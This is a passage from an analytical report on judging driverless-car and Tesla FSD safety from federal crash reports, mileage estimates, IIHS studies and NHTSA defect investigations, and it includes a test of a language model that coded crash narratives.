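Jang measured how much this matters to a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which coded the narratives into standard categories. The model was instructed to identify the striking vehicle from the geometry of the contact alone, never from fault. It did not see the form's fields for the contact areas on each vehicle. Those fields showed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, and the model identified only 7 of them. Relying on the model's reading would have lowered the automated cars' share of strikes from 10.7% to 4.1%.

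Narratives also leave things out. The model judged from the text whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the form names a police agency, the model answered no and the narrative never mentioned the police. The same happened in 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment. The model's answer also changed in about 14% of the tests in which Jang changed only the operator's name in a narrative.

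Jang did not run these tests on people, who might be harder to sway but would also be reading accounts with facts missing. Whoever does the coding, the assessor should take injuries, airbags and contact areas from the fixed fields, and remove the company's name from the narrative before coding begins. The company fills in the fixed fields too, but a contact area is harder to slant than a sentence. If a crash matters to the conclusion, a police report or a video is a better check than another reading of the narrative.

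### Tesla's redactions

A company may claim confidentiality for only three items in a report: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the narrative. NHTSA withholds a claimed item from the public until its chief counsel rules on the claim. The company is supposed to mark the specific words in the narrative that need protection, and NHTSA asks it to keep such claims narrow.

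According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla was for most of a year the only ADS operator to withhold the whole narrative for every crash, while Waymo, Zoox and others described their crashes in detail. In spring 2026, Tesla refiled its old ADS reports without the confidentiality claims. The reports covered 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

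The narratives, as Electrek lists them, divide as follows:

- In six crashes, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped. Three were rear-end collisions by cars or trucks, and the others involved a pedicab, a motor scooter and a city bus.
- In one, an SUV hit it from behind as it crept forward at 2 miles an hour. The safety monitor later sought medical care, which made this the worst of the 17 for injuries.
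- In six, the Tesla hit a fixed object: a fence, a chain, a pole, a construction barricade and, in two cases, a kerb.
- In two, its mirror caught a parked tow truck or a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street.
- The other two involved a dog that ran into the road and a car reversing in a parking lot.

Remote operators were driving in two of the crashes with fixed objects. Both times, the safety monitor had asked for help and the remote operator had taken over. One car then hit a fence at 8 miles an hour, and the other hit a barricade at 9. One of the kerb strikes followed a punctured tyre. That leaves five crashes in which the software drove an undamaged car into something stationary. All five happened at 18 miles an hour or less, and none involved an injury.

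Electrek, which had repeatedly criticised the redactions, concluded that most of the crashes were not the fault of Tesla's software. Judging by the narratives alone, that is fair for nine of the 17: the seven in which someone else ran into the car, the one involving the dog and the one involving the reversing car. But Tesla wrote the narratives, so they are likely to favour the company. Electrek also asks whether overcautious driving helped cause the collision at 2 miles an hour, and a short account from the company isn't enough to settle that.

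Withholding the narratives hurt Tesla in one respect, because critics who counted its crashes could not exclude the ones other drivers had caused. It also hid remote operators' role in the two crashes that involved them. That role matters because Tesla also refused to tell Senator Markey how often remote staff step in. An assessor could have worked out some of the other withheld details from the report's fixed fields, since the object struck and the car's movement before impact were never eligible for confidentiality.

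The release covered only ADS reports. Crashes involving FSD in customers' cars are in the Level 2 file. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) released a letter in which two senators said that Tesla still regularly redacted the details of these crashes and that no other company did so. Tesla probably was still withholding its Level 2 narratives then, but the letter's source for the claim is a blog post from November 2025, months before the ADS release. The letter also overstates what NHTSA allows when it asks why Tesla may redact "all details", since the order lets companies redact only three items. The narrative column of the latest Level 2 file will show whether Tesla still withholds its narratives.

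The senators have a point about NHTSA's role. Its chief counsel can reject a claim of confidentiality, but the senators saw no sign that NHTSA had rejected any of Tesla's. Consumer Reports argues that details of crashes on public roads should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. NHTSA replied in May that it would keep reviewing whether the law lets it publish more of what companies mark as confidential.

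### The audit of Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an *audit query*, a check on whether a company is meeting its reporting duties, after noticing that Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of the company learning of the crash (Shepardson, 2025). According to NHTSA's opening summary (2025), Tesla submitted some of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis, and blamed a fault in its data collection that it said it had since fixed.

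The first version of *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which NHTSA sent on 25 September, listed 123 reports that appeared to be late. NHTSA also said it had received information about crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged that customers had reported to Tesla but that Tesla might never have passed on. It asked Tesla to list every such crash since August 2021.

In a revised letter on 10 October, NHTSA dropped its request for that list. It asked how Tesla handles complaints that its vehicle data don't confirm, why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, and whether Tesla had finished searching a backlog of older data for crashes it should have reported. The first question matters because the order counts an allegation as notice. If Tesla waited for its data to confirm each complaint, it would violate the order and miss crashes that destroyed the car's communications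 equipment.

Tesla sent a first response on 21 November. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret "in perpetuity", because they describe how the company finds and investigates incidents and because "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. In December Tesla made a similar request for data it had given NHTSA on 22 other incidents reported under the order. The public can read NHTSA's questions but may never see most of the answers.

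Tesla was still dealing with the audit in January 2026, when it asked for more time to answer questions in a separate investigation of FSD. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla called responding to several inquiries at once "unduly burdensome" and argued that it lowered the quality of its answers. NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion to the audit or a penalty. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If each late report were a separate violation, maximum fines for 123 reports would reach that ceiling after about six weeks.

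Recent months in the file may be incomplete. An assessor should group crashes by the month they happened, since a late batch would otherwise look like a sudden rise, and should keep a copy of each monthly release to see what companies add later. The assessor can also easily calculate the gap between the month of a crash and the date of its first report. A long gap is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have learned of the crash late, as Ford did.

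### What NHTSA declined to add

NHTSA received fourteen comments on the order in spring 2026 and changed nothing in response. The agency argued that the order exists for early warning and said it can still ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation, but that doesn't help an insurer or a researcher.

NHTSA said that reporting near misses would add to companies' work, that even minor collisions rarely give it anything to act on, and that it has other sources, such as drivers' complaints and news reports. Its inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD partly supports the last point. Of the 80 violations it had documented by December 2025, 62 came from drivers' complaints and only 14 from Tesla, by Electrek's count. But if a robotaxi runs a red light with nobody aboard and hits nothing, there is no driver to complain, and NHTSA may never hear of it.

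Some commenters wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA answered that verification would cause delay and that it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, which is why an allegation is enough to trigger one. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints. Delay is a reasonable objection to verifying the first report, but not to checking a sample of reports six months later. NHTSA also lists IIHS and the transport departments of Texas and Virginia among those who raised issues with the reporting requirements and the public data. It promised only to consider presenting the data in ways that would help the public review them.

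The carmakers' alliance asked NHTSA to reduce reporting by dropping Level 2 systems, excluding minor damage, and shortening the engagement window from thirty seconds to five, in line with European practice. NHTSA kept Level 2 because those reports had informed "numerous" investigations. It kept the thirty-second window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. A five-second window, which Tesla already uses in its own safety statistics, would have removed some crashes from the file.

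The alliance has a better case on workload. NHTSA estimates about two hours per report, or 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry, which is roughly ten full-time jobs. But a company has to screen every crash it hears about to find the reportable ones. The alliance says that between 2018 and 2022 manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under a separate rule, and that about half of new cars now offer Level 2 steering. It does not estimate the hours itself. It also complains that the data are of limited use without mileage, but does not recommend adding mileage.

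### How long the order will last

The order runs for three years from its issue date, so it expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget must also approve NHTSA's collection of the reports. It last did so in March 2023, for three years. In 2026 NHTSA applied for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Under federal law, nobody has to respond to a collection of information that lacks valid approval, so a company might argue that it was free not to file for a time. The file that Jang used includes crashes up to August 2026, so reporting did not stop.

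In May 2026 NHTSA said it was planning to turn the order into a permanent regulation (RIN 2127-AM63). The alliance also wants a regulation, because it thinks a duty that will soon cover most new cars should go through the full public process. It would also like a national system to replace state reporting, and NHTSA has said it wants to supplant what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. A regulation would be harder to withdraw than an order. But if it also overrode state reporting rules, assessors could lose the mileage data that California has just begun to collect from commercial driverless services.

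## From crash counts to risk when mileage is missing

When a company doesn't publish its mileage, an assessor can still use outside evidence to estimate upper or lower limits for it, or ask questions that can be answered without it. Either way, it helps to know how many miles are needed to support a safety claim.

### How much driving a claim needs

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a particular kind of event, such as a death. If events happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is the one at which:

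e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on a fleet's event rate is about 3/*n* after *n* miles with no events. To show that its rate is below *r*, a fleet therefore needs about 3/*r* miles without an event.

American roads had an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 270 million miles, the distance a fleet with no deaths would need to drive to show that its death rate is lower. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), was 0.99, which would raise the requirement to about 300 million miles. If the fleet has had one death, the 3 becomes 4.7, and it would need about 430 million miles to show that its death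 rate is below the 2025 rate.

Kalra and Paddock made this argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. They used 2013 rates for human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
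| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for some events, since any real fleet will have them. It gives how far a fleet that really was 20% safer would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving it.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could show before launch, by test driving alone, that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and no fleet they knew of was that large. Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That distance is about enough to support only the weakest claim about deaths, and only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds for a company with fifty cars.

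Injuries are more common, so a comparison based on them can require far fewer miles, though the number depends on the benchmark. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would show a lower rate. That is a fifth of the 3.9 million miles in the table, probably in large part because Waymo's benchmark covers busy city streets and the RAND figure covers the whole country.

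Airbag deployments are rarer than injuries and more common than deaths. Tesla claims that cars using FSD go around 5 million miles between major collisions, seven times the US average (O'Kane, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, 2025). Reuters (2026) found that Tesla's US average included about three times as many crashes as a count of airbag deployments would. Together, these figures put the average American vehicle at very roughly one deployment every 2 million miles, so a fleet would need about 6 million miles without one. Airbag deployments are also useful to an assessor because nobody has to judge whether a crash was serious enough to count.

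Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles are far too few to show that its injury crash rate is below the human benchmark Waymo uses. Even with no injury crashes, the upper bound on that rate would be 3 ÷ 380,000, or 7.9 per million miles, about twice the benchmark.

A fleet can also fail the test without being dangerous. At the mileage the rule requires, a system exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of a clean record, and one twice as safe has a 22% chance. The rule also assumes the rate stays the same, so if a company changes its software substantially, miles from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

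### What known mileage makes possible

Outsiders can use published mileage to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did this for Waymo in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study of July 2026 that covered four cities from 2021 to 2024. They started with every company's ADS reports in the federal file and reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They then removed 239 that didn't happen on a public road, weren't crashes or happened while a human was driving, and two more with unusable narratives, which left 736.

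Most of those 736 incidents were too minor to appear in police records of human driving. The three researchers therefore read each narrative and judged whether the incident was police-reportable, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They treated every airbag deployment as reportable. At least two of them had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577, then counted every "maybe" as a crash to avoid making the cars look safer than they were.

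Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, based on police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates. The human rate excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Waymo compared with humans |
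|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

In Austin, two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million, so the result is almost meaningless. In San Francisco the range is about 1.0 to 2.3 per million, so Waymo's advantage there is barely statistically significant. The human figure for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. If human drivers crash more per mile in the dense city than around it, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

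The judgement about police reports has a large effect on the result. Of the 64 crashes, 25 were a "yes" and 39 a "maybe". Counting only the "yes" cases gives 0.5 crashes per million miles, 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless contacts, however slight, gives 7.4 per million, 83% above it. This second method, which compares all the contacts in the federal file with police-reported human crashes, would make even a very safe fleet look dangerous.

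The researchers' only check on their judgement was whether the federal reports mentioned police involvement. The reports did so in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. These percentages fall in the expected order, but a fair number of crashes were misclassified.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, but part of that difference is unrelated to driving, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and there were fewer people to hurt. The cars had no fatal crashes, but that is weak evidence of safety, for the reason Kalra and Paddock gave. At the human rate, we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

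Teoh and colleagues call their judgement of narratives subjective and say many narratives lack detail. Official estimates of human mileage in Phoenix and San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error, but the researchers found this made little difference to the result. They point out that average human driving includes drunk and distracted driving, so a car can beat the average without being safe in any absolute sense. Their figures apply only to Waymo.

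### Comparing kinds of crash

Jang used two methods that need no mileage and can therefore include every company in the federal ADS file. One compares the mix of crash types in that file with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. From 2021 to 2024, the years both sources cover, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The ranges reflect different definitions of a serious crash.

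A fleet can have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than human drivers do and still have as many of them per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them single-vehicle. An automated fleet covers the same distance and also has 20 single-vehicle crashes, but other drivers run into it so often that its total is 200. Its single-vehicle share is 10% instead of 20%, although its rate of single-vehicle crashes per mile is the same.

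The method is more useful for finding weaknesses to investigate, provided that both sides count similar crashes. About 13% of human crashes in the IIHS data involved a single vehicle, while six of Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin were with fixed objects. The difference might point to trouble with low-speed manoeuvres, but some of it comes from the reporting rules, because Tesla has to report a clipped kerb and people rarely tell the police about one. Jang found that the result for reversing crashes also depended on which crashes counted as serious. They appeared to be 10.3 times as large a share for driverless cars when any tow made a crash serious, and vanished when only a tow of the other party's vehicle did.

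When Jang's language model sorted the narratives into crash types, its labels matched the reports' fixed fields only 74% of the time. The model put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so its mistakes probably weaken the single-vehicle finding rather than create it. The federal form has no field against which to check the turning crashes directly.

The other method, *quasi-induced exposure*, compares how often a vehicle hits others with how often others hit it. It relies on the assumption that how often a vehicle is hit from behind depends mostly on how much it drives. If so, the number of times a fleet is rear-ended can stand in for its missing mileage, and dividing the number of times it rear-ends others by that number shows how prone it is to hit other vehicles. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is exactly 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle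 and one struck vehicle.

In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, Jang found that driverless cars hit someone else about once for every eight times someone hit them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, which dominates the data, the ratio was 0.143 and the interval widened to between 0 and 0.45. That whole interval is still below 1, but the ratio is an average across several companies, so it doesn't show that any particular company's ratio is below 1.

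The method's weak point is the assumption that exposure alone determines how often a car gets hit. A fleet that strikes 10 vehicles and gets struck 40 times has a ratio of 0.25. If a software update makes it brake abruptly and other drivers now hit it 80 times, the ratio falls to 0.125, and the fleet looks twice as safe even though it has become more dangerous to drive behind.

Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of these rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for cars driven by people. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how suddenly the cars had stopped.

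The IIHS figures allow a better check, at least for Waymo. In two-car rear-end crashes, its driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead 2 times and were struck 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. With mileage included, their rate of striking other vehicles was 0.09 times the human rate. The ratio made Waymo look slightly worse than it was because its cars were also hit less often per mile than human drivers were. Two strikes are too few for a reliable comparison, though, and the ratio could make another company look better than it is.

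Few developers that publish no safety data have had enough crashes for this method to work. In Tesla's 17 Austin narratives, other vehicles rear-ended the robotaxi at least four times, and it never rear-ended another vehicle. An average human driver would have a four-to-zero record by chance about one time in sixteen.

Neither method gives a crash rate. A fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and a low ratio of strikes and still crash five times as often per mile as human drivers.

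### Putting limits on the missing mileage

To calculate a crash rate, an assessor has to estimate the mileage. They can usually find an upper and a lower bound for it.

Fleet size sets an upper limit on mileage. At the 25 miles an hour Kalra and Paddock use, a car that never stopped would cover 219,000 miles a year. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Austin city officials put Tesla's robotaxi fleet there at about 50 cars. Fifty cars could have driven at most about 8.2 million miles in the nine months from July 2025 to March 2026. The real figure must be far lower, because robotaxis wait for passengers, charge and sit in traffic.

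An assessor needs a count of cars from a source other than the company. In January, Elon Musk said Tesla had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Reuters called this false because the Bay Area service uses human drivers. An assessor who assumed all 500 were driverless would set the limit ten times too high.

Permits can narrow the range of possible mileage, sometimes to zero. In California, Tesla has a permit only for testing with a safety driver, so it can't legally have driven any driverless miles on public roads there. State filings provide a lower limit. Zoox reported 1.2 million test miles in California for the year to November 2025, so its national total for that year must be at least that high.

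Ride counts can also be used to estimate mileage. If a company announces 100,000 rides and the average trip is 5 miles, its cars have driven 500,000 miles with paying passengers. They have also driven empty to pickups, to chargers and while waiting for rides. If 40% of all their driving is empty, the total is about 830,000 miles. Paid miles are therefore also a lower limit on total miles.

Companies sometimes disclose mileage indirectly. Tesla's results for the fourth quarter of 2025 included a chart of cumulative robotaxi miles, but sources apparently disagree on the total. *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* puts it at about 500,000 miles up to November 2025, while Fortune gives about 700,000 *paid* miles for the same period.

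### Seventeen crashes in Austin

We can use these two estimates to work out a rough rate for the 17 crashes that Tesla reported in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026. Both estimates stop in November, five months into that nine-month period. If the fleet kept the same pace, we can multiply them by 9/5 to get totals of 0.9 million and 1.26 million miles. Fortune's later figure of 800,000 miles by mid-January suggests a total between the two.

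The count of 17 is also uncertain. With different luck, the same cars driving the same miles could have had 12 crashes or 23. The exact 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from 9.9 to 27.2. If the expected count were 9.9, there would be a 2.5% chance of 17 or more crashes, and if it were 27.2, there would be a 2.5% chance of 17 or fewer.

| Assumed mileage | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
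|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million (low estimate) | 18.9 | 11.0 to 30.2 |
| 1.26 million (high estimate) | 13.5 | 7.9 to 21.6 |
| 8.2 million (upper limit from fleet size) | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.3 |

With the two press estimates of mileage, chance variation in the crash count adds more uncertainty to the crash rate than mileage does. The top of the interval for the count is 2.7 times the bottom, while the high mileage estimate is only 1.4 times the low one. If Tesla had never published its chart, mileage would be the larger source of uncertainty, because an assessor who knew only the size of the fleet could not rule out a mileage nine times the low estimate.

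What counts as a crash matters more than either. Tesla's 17 crashes include kerb strikes and clipped mirrors, while the rate of 3.48 per million that IIHS found for human drivers in Austin includes only crashes reported to the police. Tesla's 13.5 or 18.9 per million is four or five times that rate, but the two don't cover the same kinds of crashes. Across all the companies that Teoh and colleagues examined, 22% of contacts were serious enough to count or might have been. At that share, about 4 of Tesla's 17 would count. Allowing for chance and for both mileage estimates, 4 crashes imply a rate between 0.9 and 11.4 per million, or from a quarter of the human rate to more than three times it.

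The 22% is only a rough guide to Tesla's crashes. It comes from reports filed before June 2025, when companies had to report more of the trivial bumps, so Tesla's share may be higher. Now that Tesla has released its crash narratives, applying the IIHS question to each one would give a better estimate.

Press calculations have tended to skip this step. Electrek's figure of a crash every 55,000 miles and Fortune's of one every 57,000 both count every report. Fortune then compared its figure with Tesla's own benchmark for minor collisions. Tesla says it derived that benchmark by applying the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas to its estimate for the whole country. It detects minor collisions with the sensors that control the airbags, which would probably not register a mirror brushing a trailer hitch.

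The safety monitors bias the figures in Tesla's favour. All 17 crashes happened with a monitor in the car whose job was to prevent them. If the monitors prevented one crash for each one that happened, the software on its own would have had 34. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* (2025) notes that Tesla has released no data on how often the monitors stepped in, so nobody outside the company can correct for their effect. Remote staff were driving in two of the crashes, but ArenaEV points out that the file includes remote interventions only when they end in a collision, so it can't be used to calculate how often remote interventions lead to crashes.

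Given the evidence from Austin, Tesla's robotaxis could therefore be safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. The evidence is too weak to support headlines that put their crash rate at three or four times the human rate, or any claim from Tesla that they are safer.

### Tesla's own statistics

Tesla knows how far its customers' cars have driven with FSD and publishes crash rates calculated from that mileage. Its figures show how much a company can improve its apparent record by choosing the comparison.

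Tesla claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes as the average vehicle when using FSD or Autopilot, but it counted airbag crashes for its own cars and tow-away crashes for the average vehicle. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both and got about three times. He warned that, because of other flaws, even this figure did not mean FSD was three times safer. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times, but it still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes.

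Tesla defends the choice on its safety page. It considered three federal databases and chose the one that samples crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, because their severity came closest to that of the major collisions it tracks. Of the other two, one contains only fatal crashes and the other contains mostly crashes that only damaged property. Tesla also says it adjusted the data as little as possible to avoid introducing bias. This is a reasonable case for picking that database, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used all the crashes in it, when the database also records which ones set off an airbag.

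The age of the cars is a separate problem, since Teslas average 4.1 years old and US vehicles 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Tesla's own data suggest how much this could matter. Its *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of evidence for European regulators, compares FSD separately with newer manually driven Teslas, which have features such as automatic emergency braking, and with early ones that lack them. Dividing one result by the other shows how the two manual groups compare.

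| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD, against newer manual Teslas | Major collisions with FSD, against early manual Teslas | Implied: newer manual against early manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main roads | 69% lower | 90% lower | 68% lower |
| Busy town streets | 50% lower | 74% lower | 48% lower |
| Residential streets | 40% lower | 71% lower | 52% lower |

With no FSD involved, newer Teslas had at most about half as many major collisions per mile as early ones. The owners and models also differ, so the safety features may not explain the whole difference. Dividing the sevenfold claim by three for the airbag mismatch leaves 2.3, and halving that for newer cars leaves about 1.2. This rough calculation doesn't estimate FSD's true effect, but it shows that these two choices alone could account for most of the advertised advantage.

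In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the engineer Koopman quotes Tesla's reason for counting crashes that happen within five seconds after FSD is turned off, which is that a driver needs time to notice a hazard and take over. That justifies having a window, but not ending it at five seconds. A driver may need longer than that to recover from the car's mistake, but some crashes twenty seconds after a takeover will have nothing to do with FSD. Tesla could resolve this by publishing two counts, one with its own window and one with NHTSA's thirty-second window. Koopman credits Tesla with including crashes regardless of who was at fault, which removes one way to make the figures look better.

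Tesla's data can also miss crashes when poor mobile coverage or damage stops a car from transmitting. The Office of Senator Markey cites reports that damage prevented transmission in several fatal crashes. The missing crashes matter most in the comparison with the national average, because the federal sample is drawn from police reports, which don't depend on the car transmitting data. They matter less when Tesla compares FSD with its own manually driven cars, as long as the same proportion of crashes is missing from both groups.

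Tesla regards that comparison within its own fleet as the most valid one, and it is much better than the comparison with the national average because the cars are similar and Tesla uses the same sensors to identify collisions in both groups. But people use FSD in easier places. In North America in 2025, highways accounted for 63% of FSD miles on Tesla's latest hardware and 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. Suppose that crashes are four times as common per mile off the highway, and that FSD makes no difference to safety. The average crash rate with FSD would still be about 20% lower, only because more of its miles are on highways.

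To account for this, the dashboard compares the groups separately on each type of road, and the rate of major collisions is still 40% to 69% lower with FSD. Those are the strongest figures Tesla has published. They don't show what would have happened if the same drivers had driven the same trips by hand, because drivers can switch FSD off when a junction looks difficult or the rain gets heavy. Tesla acknowledges on the dashboard that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as "observational associations", not proof of cause. On its American safety page, however, it calls the benefit "clear and undeniable".

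Tesla published the dashboard before a European vote on approving FSD, as Alvarez reported in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (2026). It includes 793,000 miles driven by Tesla's engineering cars in eight European countries, with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". By the rule of three, that record rules out only rates above one such collision per 264,000 miles. Tesla claims one major collision per 5 million miles for its American customers, so a rate nearly twenty times as high could still have produced no collisions in the European test. Counting only collisions "due to" FSD also lets Tesla decide which ones qualify, a choice its American figures don't allow.

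## Federal defect investigations as a source of evidence

NHTSA keeps much of what it learns in a defect investigation confidential, but it publishes its own letters and summaries, which often contain facts the company never released. When a company publishes no safety data, these documents can be the best public evidence.

### How a case moves from complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation runs most of these cases and gives each one a code. In PE24031, PE stands for preliminary evaluation and 24 for the year the case opened.

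| Stage | What NHTSA has to decide | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition (DP) | Whether to investigate because a member of the public asked it to | Tesla robotaxis in school zones, October 2026 |
| Audit query (AQ) | Whether a company has met a legal duty, such as reporting crashes or certifying a vehicle | Tesla's Cybercab, September 2026 |
| Preliminary evaluation (PE) | Whether a possible defect deserves deeper investigation | Waymo and school buses, October 2025 |
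| Engineering analysis (EA) | Whether the evidence supports a recall | Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, March 2026 |
| Recall query (RQ) | Whether an earlier recall solved the problem | Waymo and school buses, November 2026 |

A case can skip stages, and NHTSA can close it at any stage. Most recalls are formally voluntary. The company decides that a defect exists and files a report describing the fault and the remedy. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after a public meeting, and the company can challenge the order in court. The two sides usually settle the matter before then.

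NHTSA can open a case with little evidence. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a single incident, which the agency found in a media report. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) followed a petition with links to three videos. In January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, NHTSA opened an investigation the same day Waymo filed its crash report.

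NHTSA normally publishes an opening summary of a page or two, its information requests, redacted versions of the company's answers, a closing summary, and the report for any recall. It sometimes publishes correspondence too.

### Reading an opening summary

The line marked "Prompted By" shows where the case came from. A table below it counts incidents by source. "ODI" means complaints that people sent to NHTSA, "Manufacturer" means incidents the company supplied, and "EWR" means the early-warning reports that carmakers file about injury claims and similar matters. Most other sources, including crash reports under the Standing General Order, go under "Other".

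The total can overstate the evidence. In the school-zone case, the table shows four incidents, but one is the petition itself and the other three are the petitioner's videos, so all four come from one person. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to investigate the allegation.

The "Population" line gives the number of vehicles involved, which helps in estimating a fleet's mileage from its size, but the number is only an estimate at this stage. NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, and Waymo's own recall report two months later covered 3,067. An assessor who had used NHTSA's number as an upper limit would have set the limit about a third too low.

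### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The investigation of FSD in poor visibility shows how much an outsider can learn from the later documents. Tesla began moving away from radar in 2021, so FSD relies on cameras alone. A *degradation detection system* is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA opened PE24031 in October 2024, after four crashes suggested that the warnings came too late or not at all.

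Seventeen months later, on 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that it had by then counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD had either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

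All nine crashes appear to have reached NHTSA through Tesla. The table lists two under the manufacturer and seven under "Other", and the summary lists seven crash reports that Tesla filed under the General Order. None came from a complaint to the agency. The count therefore depends on how well Tesla can find such crashes in its own records, and Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period, so nine is best read as a minimum.

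According to the summary, Tesla had developed an update to the detection system, and its own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That doesn't mean the update would have prevented them, and by the same analysis it would have made no difference to the other six. After seventeen months, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

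Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier, on 28 November 2023. Delays like this led NHTSA to audit Tesla's reporting. The timing suggests that the fatal crash prompted the update, but NHTSA gives only the dates and doesn't draw that conclusion.

### What the questions reveal

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 numbered requests. Some are standard questions that also appear in the agency's letters in other cases, such as how many vehicles have the system, what tests the company has run and what changes it has made. An assessor can skim these and concentrate on the questions that only someone who had seen the company's documents could ask.

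Several in this letter are of that kind:

- NHTSA asks for everything behind a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. It wants the emails, meeting notes and test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.
- It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime.
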